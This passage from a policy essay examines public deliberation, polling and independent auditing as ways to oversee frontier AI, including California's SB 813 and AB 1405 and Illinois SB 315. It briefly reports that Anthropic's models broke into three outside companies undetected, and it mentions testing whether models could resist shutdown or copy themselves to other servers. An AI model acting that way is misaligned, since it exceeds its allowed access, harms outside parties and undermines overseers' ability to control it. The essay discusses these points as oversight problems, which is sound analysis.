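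The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a much longer document written by its own staff, who also sought comments from outside experts.

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. Each of the ten winners tried its own method on its own participants, so the programme produced a set of tools but no single public verdict. OpenAI then set up a team to continue the work. In August 2025 that team compared the opinions of more than 1,000 people around the world with OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some of the rules and decided itself which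 changes to make.

Meta commissioned Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University to run community forums. In October 2023, samples totaling 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice. Most participants would let a chatbot use past conversations or behave like a human, as long as its users knew. Meta said the results would inform its work but didn't promise to adopt them. It later held another forum, on AI agents, and in 2025 Stanford announced one with several companies, including Cohere and PayPal.

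In all three cases, people mainly discussed how a chatbot should behave. That is a reasonable question to ask the public, and their answers may have improved some products. But no participant could order Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta to keep a dangerous model off the market. A government can ask broader questions. During Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, for example, 60 residents chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI, though they had no power over any company either.

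### Engaged California

California's Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, a state programme for public deliberation. Its first project, after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, asked survivors what they needed to recover. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), a Los Angeles Times op-ed in favour of the programme, reports that more than 900 survivors weighed 19 policy options. It credits their plan with influencing decisions about burying power lines and building fire-resistant homes. Survivors knew first-hand what they had lost, so they were unusually well qualified to advise.

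The programme opened to the whole state in May 2026 with a questionnaire about AI and work, which closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The state then held live discussions in smaller groups. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part in the surveys and discussions.

The participants were not a random sample of Californians. Any Californian could answer the questionnaire, and *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) told respondents that they could ask to be considered for the live discussions. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Governor of California, 2026) said the state planned to select a smaller group "reflective of the California workforce". The op-ed had promised "a random and representative set of people". But if the state chose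 only among volunteers, even a random draw balanced by occupation would have left out everyone who never heard of the questionnaire.

The state also used AI to turn the comments into policy recommendations, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. Using AI makes it practical to go through thousands of comments, but a model could merge two different complaints or leave out a rare but important one. Participants would need to see the original comments to notice.

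California published the findings on 13 October. Participants most wanted the state to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for safe use, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted to make companies "open up their black box".

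It is hard to say what changed as a result. In May the governor had ordered state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable" (quoted in Cosio Moreno and Krumrei), which gives agencies a reason to read the report but plenty of room to ignore it. Five weeks after the report, the state released its recommendations for mandatory safety standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes consultations with the state's emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, who have both argued against leaving such choices to technical bodies alone.

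The new recommendations fit the participants' wish for rules on safe use. But California had passed its law on independent verification organisations before the findings came out, so officials were already moving towards such rules. The questionnaire was about work, so it gave the state little guidance on whether to limit AI systems that design their own successors, as one of the recommendations proposes.

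AB 2103, a proposed California law, would make the effects of public deliberations easier to trace. According to an analysis by the state legislature, the bill would require reports on who took part in each deliberation, what they recommended and what had happened to the previous year's recommendations.

### Polls, advice and binding decisions

Opinion polls reach a more representative group than Engaged California did, but they require much less of participants. In spring 2026, roughly three out of four Californians surveyed by the Carnegie Endowment said the government should require testing of advanced AI models, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The previous year's survey of 1,601 adults also found support for mandatory testing and for industry helping to write safety guidelines (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Californians who want mandatory tests may therefore still be happy for companies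 to help design them.

The 2026 result is good evidence that a legislator who votes for mandatory testing is doing what most Californians want. She can't use it to decide which harms to test for or how strict to be, because respondents weren't choosing between, say, a one in 1,000 and a one in a million chance of failure. It also doesn't show how many would still support testing if it delayed a medicine they needed.

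The wording of a question can also make support look deeper than it is. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about AI regulation. While 81% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system "deemed risky", only 49% said the government, rather than technology companies, should have the final say on safety standards. 30% trusted the government more than developers such as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. Few people would defend releasing something already described as risky, so the 81% figure doesn't show who the public thinks should decide what counts as risky.

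A poll can also let people avoid trade-offs. In the October poll that Theusch's interview accompanied, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also thought economic growth was highly important. Respondents could call both highly important without deciding what to do if a safety rule slowed growth.

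Deliberation better shows what people would choose after facing that conflict. Members of a well-chosen group may revise their views as they learn what people would have to give up for a very low risk limit, and their reasons would help a legislature more than another poll would. But their conclusion would still be advice, because nobody elected them.

In 2019 the French government convened 150 citizens, chosen by lot to reflect the population, to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level. They met seven times over several months, with pay and expert help, and made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or for direct adoption as regulations. But the government's 2021 climate law weakened several of the main ones, as Ter-Minassian recounts. Some participants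 also felt that the experts were steering them.

The outcome disappointed many people who had believed the promise. But parliament had a right to change the proposals, because voters had elected it to make laws and the 150 citizens had no such mandate. Macron was wrong to suggest that the citizens would have more power than he could properly give them.

Ireland separated advice from decision more clearly. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 people and a judge recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee considered its advice, and parliament called a binding referendum. In May 2018 about 66% of voters approved the change. The assembly helped politicians take up a subject that many had avoided.

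A legislature could follow the same order with AI. It could use polls to learn whether people want a limit on risk, and a deliberating group to learn which limit they would accept once they understood the trade-offs. It would then vote on the limit. The legislature would still need evaluators to find out how often a particular model fails.

### Can companies capture public participation?

Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies, has asked whether deliberation can ever be real democratic oversight when the organisation being overseen commissions it. The alternative, according to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, is that such exercises are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". She points out that companies set the agenda, so important questions may never come up, and that participants can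 only advise. She also criticises online-only discussions, narrow samples and screening out people who know little about AI.

A company could use these powers without rigging any votes. Suppose it plans to release a model that would make cyberattacks easier. It convenes 1,000 people, gives them accurate information, and asks how the model should respond to users who want medical advice. Independent moderators run the discussion fairly. The company adopts every recommendation and announces that the public has helped to govern its AI. Legislators who believe this may feel less need to pass a law, even though nobody asked the participants about cyberattacks.

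Organisers can reasonably reply that public input reduces developers' influence over a chatbot's values. Anthropic made this case when it described its 2023 experiment, admitting that developers have an outsized role in choosing those values. Without the experiment, its staff would have chosen every principle. Outside partners such as Stanford can also make the process fairer and publish results the company dislikes. Anthropic has published unflattering opinions itself. In a survey it released in June 2026, 52% of 2,228 American adults had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, according to a summary by goargulaainews.web.app (2026). Chwalisz also considers the companies' experiments useful building blocks.

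This reply is a good defence of asking people how a chatbot should behave, but it gives much less support to a company's claim that the public has overseen its decisions about risk. One way to tell consultation from oversight is to check what the company promised before it knew the answer. If 70% of a forum's members vote to delay a model for six months and the company is free to release it the next day, the forum's role is only advisory.

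There isn't yet good evidence that companies have captured public participation in AI, but in the known cases they chose the subject and kept control of the final decision.

A government can seek approval in the same way. California has 33 of the 50 leading privately held AI companies, by its own count, and its governor has a political interest in appearing to listen. But the state has a public mandate and voters can punish a governor who ignores them, so a state-run deliberation is easier to hold to account. Chwalisz's questions about the agenda and the sample still apply.

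### Letting citizens judge the experts

Most citizens' assemblies have experts inform the participants, then encourage everyone to look for agreement. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposed a more combative method in *Politics and Expertise* (2021). Experts with opposing views would argue before a group of citizens and question one another's evidence, and the citizens would then reach a verdict.

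Pamuk was reviving an idea that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to act as judges and rule only on the facts, leaving the values to politicians. Pamuk doubts that anyone can separate the two so neatly. Giving the verdict to citizens lets people without a professional stake examine the experts' value judgements. The adversarial format gives each side a reason to expose assumptions that a joint report might leave out.

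Suppose an AI company wants to sell a new model that helps chemists find drugs but might also help criminals attack hospitals. A court on Pamuk's lines could work like this:

1. A public agency, rather than the company, writes the question: should every paying customer get access to this model now?
2. One team of experts argues for release and another argues against it. Both see the same test results and get the same amount of public money.
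3. The agency draws citizens by lot, pays them, and excludes anyone with a financial stake in the answer.
4. Each team presents its case, and the other team cross-examines its experts.
5. The citizens say how convincing they found the evidence and whether the release should go ahead, and give their reasons.
6. The agency follows the verdict or explains publicly why it won't.

Suppose an expert for the company testifies that 3,000 test runs produced no serious harm. Under questioning, she would have to admit that this can't rule out a failure rate just under one in 1,000, and say whether the tests resembled real attacks. The company's team could then ask the opposing expert whether criminals can already get the same help from a rival model, and how many patients would suffer if the drug research slowed down. The citizens could decide whether 3,000 runs were enough, given what was at stake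 on each side, without redoing the statistics themselves.

The more persuasive team could win with the worse evidence. Cigarette companies spent decades making a settled question look open, and a court that gave equal time to both sides could have helped them. Cross-examination offers some protection, because an expert who invents a controversy has to defend it against someone who knows the field. The agency could also refuse to hear a case in which the evidence overwhelmingly supported one side, but that would give it some of the power Pamuk wants citizens to have.

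A small jury could also reach a different verdict from the public by chance. If 55% of the public would oppose a release and 45% would support it, a random group of 25 would contain a majority in favour about 31% of the time. For a group of 500, the chance is about 1%. But 500 people can't all question a witness, so a court might combine a small jury with a larger group that watches the hearing and votes.

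Secrecy is a harder problem, because an expert may be unable to explain how a model attacks a hospital without teaching others to do it. Closed sessions would protect the details, but the public would then have to trust the jurors' account of what they heard.

A trial would also take weeks, and companies release new models too often to hold a trial for each one. The court might do better to meet once a year, hear the arguments about a type of danger, and recommend a risk limit and how strong the evidence must be that a model meets it. If the legislature adopted the recommendation, evaluators could apply it to every new model and say whose limit they had used.

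## What would make reviewers independent of companies and answerable to the public?

Even if a legislature adopted a risk limit, reviewers would have to apply it honestly to each new model. They would need to be independent, so that the company couldn't distort their findings, and accountable, so that the public could correct their mistakes by questioning or overturning a decision or replacing whoever made it.

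A reviewer can be independent of companies or answerable to the public without being both. Suppose a billionaire leaves $1 billion to a board of AI scientists who serve for life, and a law lets them ban any model. No company could threaten their income, but voters who thought the board was blocking useful medicines for no good reason couldn't do anything about it. The Federal Aviation Administration had the opposite problem with the 737 MAX. Congress could question its leaders and change its powers, and did so after the crashes, but the agency had relied on Boeing for much of what it knew about the aircraft.

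### Paying and choosing the reviewers

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common fund to break the financial link between companies and their assessors. Each leading AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, so an assessor wouldn't lose its next fee for writing a harsh report on one company.

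Assessors would still have some reason to please the companies as a group. Suppose five companies each give $40 million a year and one threatens to leave after a bad report. The fund could lose a fifth of its budget, so its managers might start choosing more lenient assessors. The managers would have less to fear if the payments were required by law, like the fees drug companies pay the FDA.

In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic called for government or pooled funding so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes the framework at length. For now, Anthropic pays Faculty directly.

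Even with a pooled fund, companies that chose their own reviewers could pick lenient ones. The expert panel that advised California in November suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. It also proposed a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, so it apparently expected companies to keep paying them. Random assignment was part of the package that cut false reports in Gujarat, but AI has far fewer auditors to assign. Technology trade groups told California's legislature that the profession hardly exists. If only three organisations could test a model for biological risks, random assignment would send each one back to the same company about a third of the time. The company couldn't prevent an evaluator's return, but the evaluator might still go easy on it to keep its engineers helpful.

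### Jobs, shares and second opinions

A company can also influence an evaluator who owns its shares. Many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they often can't sell their shares for some time. An evaluator who still holds $500,000 in shares loses $50,000 if her report lowers the company's value by 10%. A ban on holding shares removes this reason to be lenient, but it also excludes some of the best testers unless companies let former employees sell early.

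A cooling-off period makes an evaluator wait before she takes a job at a company she has reviewed. The delay makes a future job less tempting as a reward, but it also makes evaluation a less attractive career. California considered a 12-month wait in AB 1405, its new law on AI auditors, but dropped the requirement. As enacted, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law forbids an individual auditor to seek or accept a job with the company only while she is taking part in the audit. The law is stricter about people moving from companies into auditing. For 12 months after leaving a company, an auditor can't work on an audit of anything she had a material part in there.

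Using several evaluators makes it less important that each one is perfectly independent of the company. If each of three evaluators has a 60% chance of finding and reporting a serious flaw, and their chances of failure are unrelated, at least one will report it about 94% of the time. Each also has more reason to be honest, because an evaluator that leaves out a flaw another publishes would look dishonest or incompetent. Much of this benefit disappears if all three fail for the same reason, such as the company withholding the relevant logs from all of them. A company could also quote only the most favorable report, so all three need the right to publish.

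### Access, and how much an audit can prove

A legal right of access, unlike a pooled fund, can stop a company from shutting out an evaluator who embarrasses it. SB 315, the Illinois audit law, entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators the unredacted version of a developer's latest risk report, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions.

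An auditor still has to know what to ask for. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Nobody had detected the break-ins when they happened, so an auditor who had asked Anthropic for its list of security incidents before that review would not have learned about them, however cooperative the company was.

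Readers therefore need to know how much an auditor checked and how much she took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), the framework behind the audit institute AVERI, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this. Level 1 resembles the better outside testing that companies already allow, in which auditors have limited time and access and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. Level 4 would involve continuous checks designed to work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and could support an international treaty. The framework recommends Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

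The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief test as a thorough audit, but they measure confidence in a finding, not whether the risk is acceptable.

### Who decides what the public may read?

Under Anthropic's June framework, an evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, covering the rigour of the analysis, whether the company had redacted too much, and any disagreement with the report's main claims. Evaluators would have to keep trade secrets and national security information confidential, but would otherwise generally be free to publish, including criticism of how the company had behaved during the review.

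The positions Anthropic and OpenAI took on editorial control in the autumn are hard to tell apart, although the companies appeared to disagree. According to an opinion column in the Financial Express, Amodei argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, while OpenAI called for editorial independence. Either position could still let a company decide which sentences contain secrets. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR controlled its conclusions, but OpenAI could redact the text. The practical question is who decides whether to publish a passage that the evaluator thinks is merely embarrassing and the company says is dangerous.

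The column suggests a sensible division of roles. Companies could correct errors, supply more evidence, and point out details that would help an attacker, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The public version would still contain the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and a note of any serious disagreement. This takes the decision away from the company, which has the most reason to treat embarrassing information as dangerous, but only if the company doesn't choose the reviewer.

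A company could also delay a report by raising one objection after another until its model had been on sale for a month, when the findings would be much less useful. A contract could prevent this by letting the evaluator publish after, say, 14 days, with the disputed passages blacked out until the reviewer rules on them.

### The laws in California and Illinois

California's governor signed two laws on AI reviewers on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, which Freedman's organisation Fathom sponsored, sets up a system of independent verification organisations. The Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 and no senator opposed the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

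The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how to designate these organisations and when to suspend them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but can't accept a fee that depends on the result. This rules out the most blatant deals, but doesn't address the more common problem that a company can pay a harsh verifier in full and never hire it again.

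No company has to use a verifier, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". But companies do have one new reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

The July draft of SB 813 would have required verifiers to be capable of confirming that a system kept its risk at a level "appropriate" to its purpose, the people it affected, and the severity of the possible harm, which is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The final law requires only expertise in assessing risks and identifying the metrics and methods behind the assessment. The change brings the verifiers' job closer to measurement, but the law doesn't give the decision about acceptable risk to anyone else, so companies keep it.

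AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law. From January 2029 these auditors must join a public register, through which anyone can report misconduct. They can't audit their own work or have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee doesn't by itself count as such a relationship. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

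AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list any serious gaps in the evidence or access she had, which would make it harder to pass off a four-day test as a full one. But she gives the report to the company and doesn't have to publish it or send a copy to the state, so a hospital deciding whether to trust a model may never see the list.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, lets the state's attorney general and emergency agency see the reports, and makes developers publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which mainly means writing, publishing and following its own safety framework. A company with a lax framework could therefore get a clean report by following it.

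| Law or proposal | Must companies use a reviewer? | Who chooses? | Who sees the findings? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The company | The law doesn't say | Signed; rules due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but it regulates compliance audits | The company | The company | Signed; register due by January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for the largest developers | The company | State officials; the public gets a summary | Signed; audits begin in January 2028 |
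| California's November report | Yes | Possibly state officials | State regulators, without redactions | Recommendations only |

The dates for the two California laws are deadlines, and the Governor of California has ordered agencies to fast-track both.

### California's plan for mandatory oversight

The recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the governor released in November, would fix several of these weaknesses. The state would set baseline standards and license the verifiers. Verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess models continuously, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Companies would have to give verifiers the access they need for this work. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked technical skill, CalMatters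 reported.

These proposals would mostly make reviewers more independent. A company couldn't avoid review or keep bad findings from the regulator, and it couldn't choose a gentler reviewer if officials assigned one. Oversight would also be more accountable, because state officials would answer for the standards and voters can remove the governor who appoints those officials. The public would gain less from the unredacted findings, which go to regulators, unless the law also required a public version.

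The report also proposes letting officials order an immediate shutdown. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order when the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what happened.

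According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would have the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model, and the state would step in only when they couldn't or wouldn't act. Independent technical bodies would regularly test the shutdown procedures, including whether a model could resist them or copy parts of itself to other servers. Al Bayan also reports that officials would struggle to stop models already running on servers outside the developer's control. A shutdown power is therefore most useful before a company releases a model for anyone to download.

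California's legislature would have to pass a law before any of this took effect, and it wasn't due to return until 7 December. The report also covers only catastrophic risks. Its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms, such as discrimination. That is plausible, but people who suffer those harms now would have to wait while the state built a system for catastrophic risks.

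### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers and set their conflict-of-interest rules. The largest developers would hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records. The centre would receive the results, publish summaries of the overall findings, and refer possible violations to the attorney general.

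Freedman and Hadfield support another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would also create licensed verifiers. They argue that a legal requirement would build a profession outside the companies, much as financial audits did, and would give insurers the independent information they need to price AI risk. Both have a stake in this model, since Freedman runs Fathom and Hadfield helped develop the idea of regulatory markets. Still, their argument about expertise is strong, because an evaluator with many possible employers outside the AI companies has less reason to worry about offending one of those companies.

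Under the FRONTIER Act, as Freedman and Hadfield describe it, verifiers would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds". Congress or a public agency would need to set those bounds, because a licence to check compliance doesn't authorise verifiers to choose the limit. The act was still a proposal in August, and at the end of November Amodei was still asking Congress to make audits compulsory.

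### A seat for the public

A licensing agency might protect evaluators from companies but come under the companies' influence itself. *Tripartism* (1991), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, proposes a way to make such capture harder. A regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, with the company fixing problems before it is ordered to and the regulator overlooking honest mistakes. But that relationship also makes capture easier. Replacing the regulator's staff every few months would reduce the risk but destroy the trust that cooperation depends on.

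Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the relationship and add a public-interest group to it. The group would have three powers:

- It could see all the information that the regulator has.
- It would have a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiated.
- It could take the company to court under the same law as the regulator.

Suppose a regulator privately agrees to let an AI company skip a safety test that would delay a release by a month. If a patients' organisation took part in the talks, it could ask why, publish its objection, and sue if the law required the test. The company would have to win over both the regulator and the patients' organisation.

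A company might win over a public interest group that has a seat in the regulatory process by donating to it, hiring its director, or simply making her feel important. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had become too lenient. Rival groups would then have a reason to look for signs of a deal that favoured the company. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted the information to reach the group's members, so they could see what their leaders had agreed to.

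This protection is harder to provide in AI, because some findings would help criminals. A regulator can't send thousands of members a description of how a model breaks into hospital networks. It could show the details to a few people with security clearance, but the other members would then have to trust those few, which open information was meant to avoid. The group would also need money for technical staff, and taking it from the industry or a single donor would again raise questions about the funder's influence.

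An honest group may still represent only part of the public. An organisation that worries mainly about human extinction would use the seat differently from a trade union or a disability charity. Several seats would help, but a legislature would still have to decide who deserved one.

California nearly adopted something similar. The July draft of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to set AI safety standards. Two members would have come from AI businesses, one large and one small. The others would have been an academic, a civil society representative, a worker representative, the attorney general, and the president of the state's accountancy board. They would not have had all the powers in Ayres and Braithwaite's plan, but the public would have had voting representatives on the commission.

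The final law, SB 813, has no commission. Instead, it requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It does not guarantee a place in these groups for anyone who represents the people at risk. Consumer and labour groups appear only on a list of people whom the agency consults "as appropriate".

### Votes, reasons and appeals

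Representatives on a review body can question a decision about risk, but most people will never have met them or voted for them. A legislature can give the decision a stronger mandate by voting on the risk limit. It could also set an expiry date for the limit, because one that suits one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

The law would then need to specify what happens if legislators miss the deadline. If the limit simply lapsed, a company that wanted no limit would only have to delay the vote. If the old limit stayed in force until legislators replaced it, the company would gain much less from delay. A stricter default would bar new releases until legislators voted. This would put pressure on them, but an unrelated political fight could keep useful medicines from patients.

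Voters can also create a regulator directly. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent state commission that could regulate frontier AI companies. Voter approval would give the commission a clearer mandate than any industry group has, but the commissioners still wouldn't know how much risk voters would accept unless the measure included a limit.

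People can only challenge a decision if they know the reasons for it. SB 813 requires verifiers to report each year on their methods and on any changes to their funding that affect their independence. If they redact something, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A stronger law could apply the same rules to the findings about each model. It could also require the regulator to explain which limit it applied, what evidence it relied on, and why it rejected any dissenting opinion.

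Companies can usually appeal a regulator's decision more easily than the public can. A developer that receives a shutdown order knows about it at once, has lawyers, and can show a judge how much money it is losing. A patient who thinks the regulator should have stopped a model may not know that the regulator considered doing so. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. That spares agencies from defending every choice about how to use their staff, but it also means that a regulator who is too lenient has less to fear from the courts than one who is too strict.

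### The danger of political capture

Critics of public control warn of political capture, in which officials use oversight to help their party, their allies or their own careers. A governor with a shutdown power could threaten a company that had criticised him, or spare one that had donated to his campaign. Both parties pose this risk. President Trump has called warnings about AI safety a hoax, while Governor Newsom, who promoted California's plan, is widely expected to run for president.

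The argument over SB 813's commission produced two useful safeguards. The governor would have appointed five of its seven members. The advocacy group Encode wanted the legislature to choose a meaningful share of them, so that no single branch had undue influence. The bill's author agreed to let the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one each. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill didn't specify whether the commission's standards had to follow the state's normal rulemaking process, with public notice, evidence and court review. The Chamber represents companies that might benefit from slower rules, but it was right about this. The same procedures would make it harder for a politician to write a standard aimed at one company.

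The Chamber also doubted that seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as medicine and banking. Specialist working groups could draft the standards for the commission to approve, as suggested in the committee's analysis. That would provide the needed expertise and still leave a few identifiable people responsible for the standards.

Political capture is a strong reason to keep politicians away from test results, because an official who can edit an evaluator's report can hide a danger as easily as a company can. A law could protect evaluators by giving them fixed terms, a budget set several years ahead, and the right to publish without a minister's approval.

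Political pressure is a weak reason to keep politicians from setting the limit on acceptable risk. People disagree about how much danger to accept in return for new medicines, and a legislator who votes for the limit her constituents want is doing her job. She may also vote for a lax limit because an AI company employs thousands of people in her district. But if private experts set the limit instead, the company could lobby them too, and voters couldn't remove them.

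Politicians can also help a company by doing nothing, which attracts less attention than changing a rule. Suppose a verifier reports that a popular model exceeds the legal limit, and the regulator leaves it on the market until after an election. A law could require the regulator to act on such a report within a week or publish its reasons for not acting. It could also let the people at risk ask a court to enforce that deadline.
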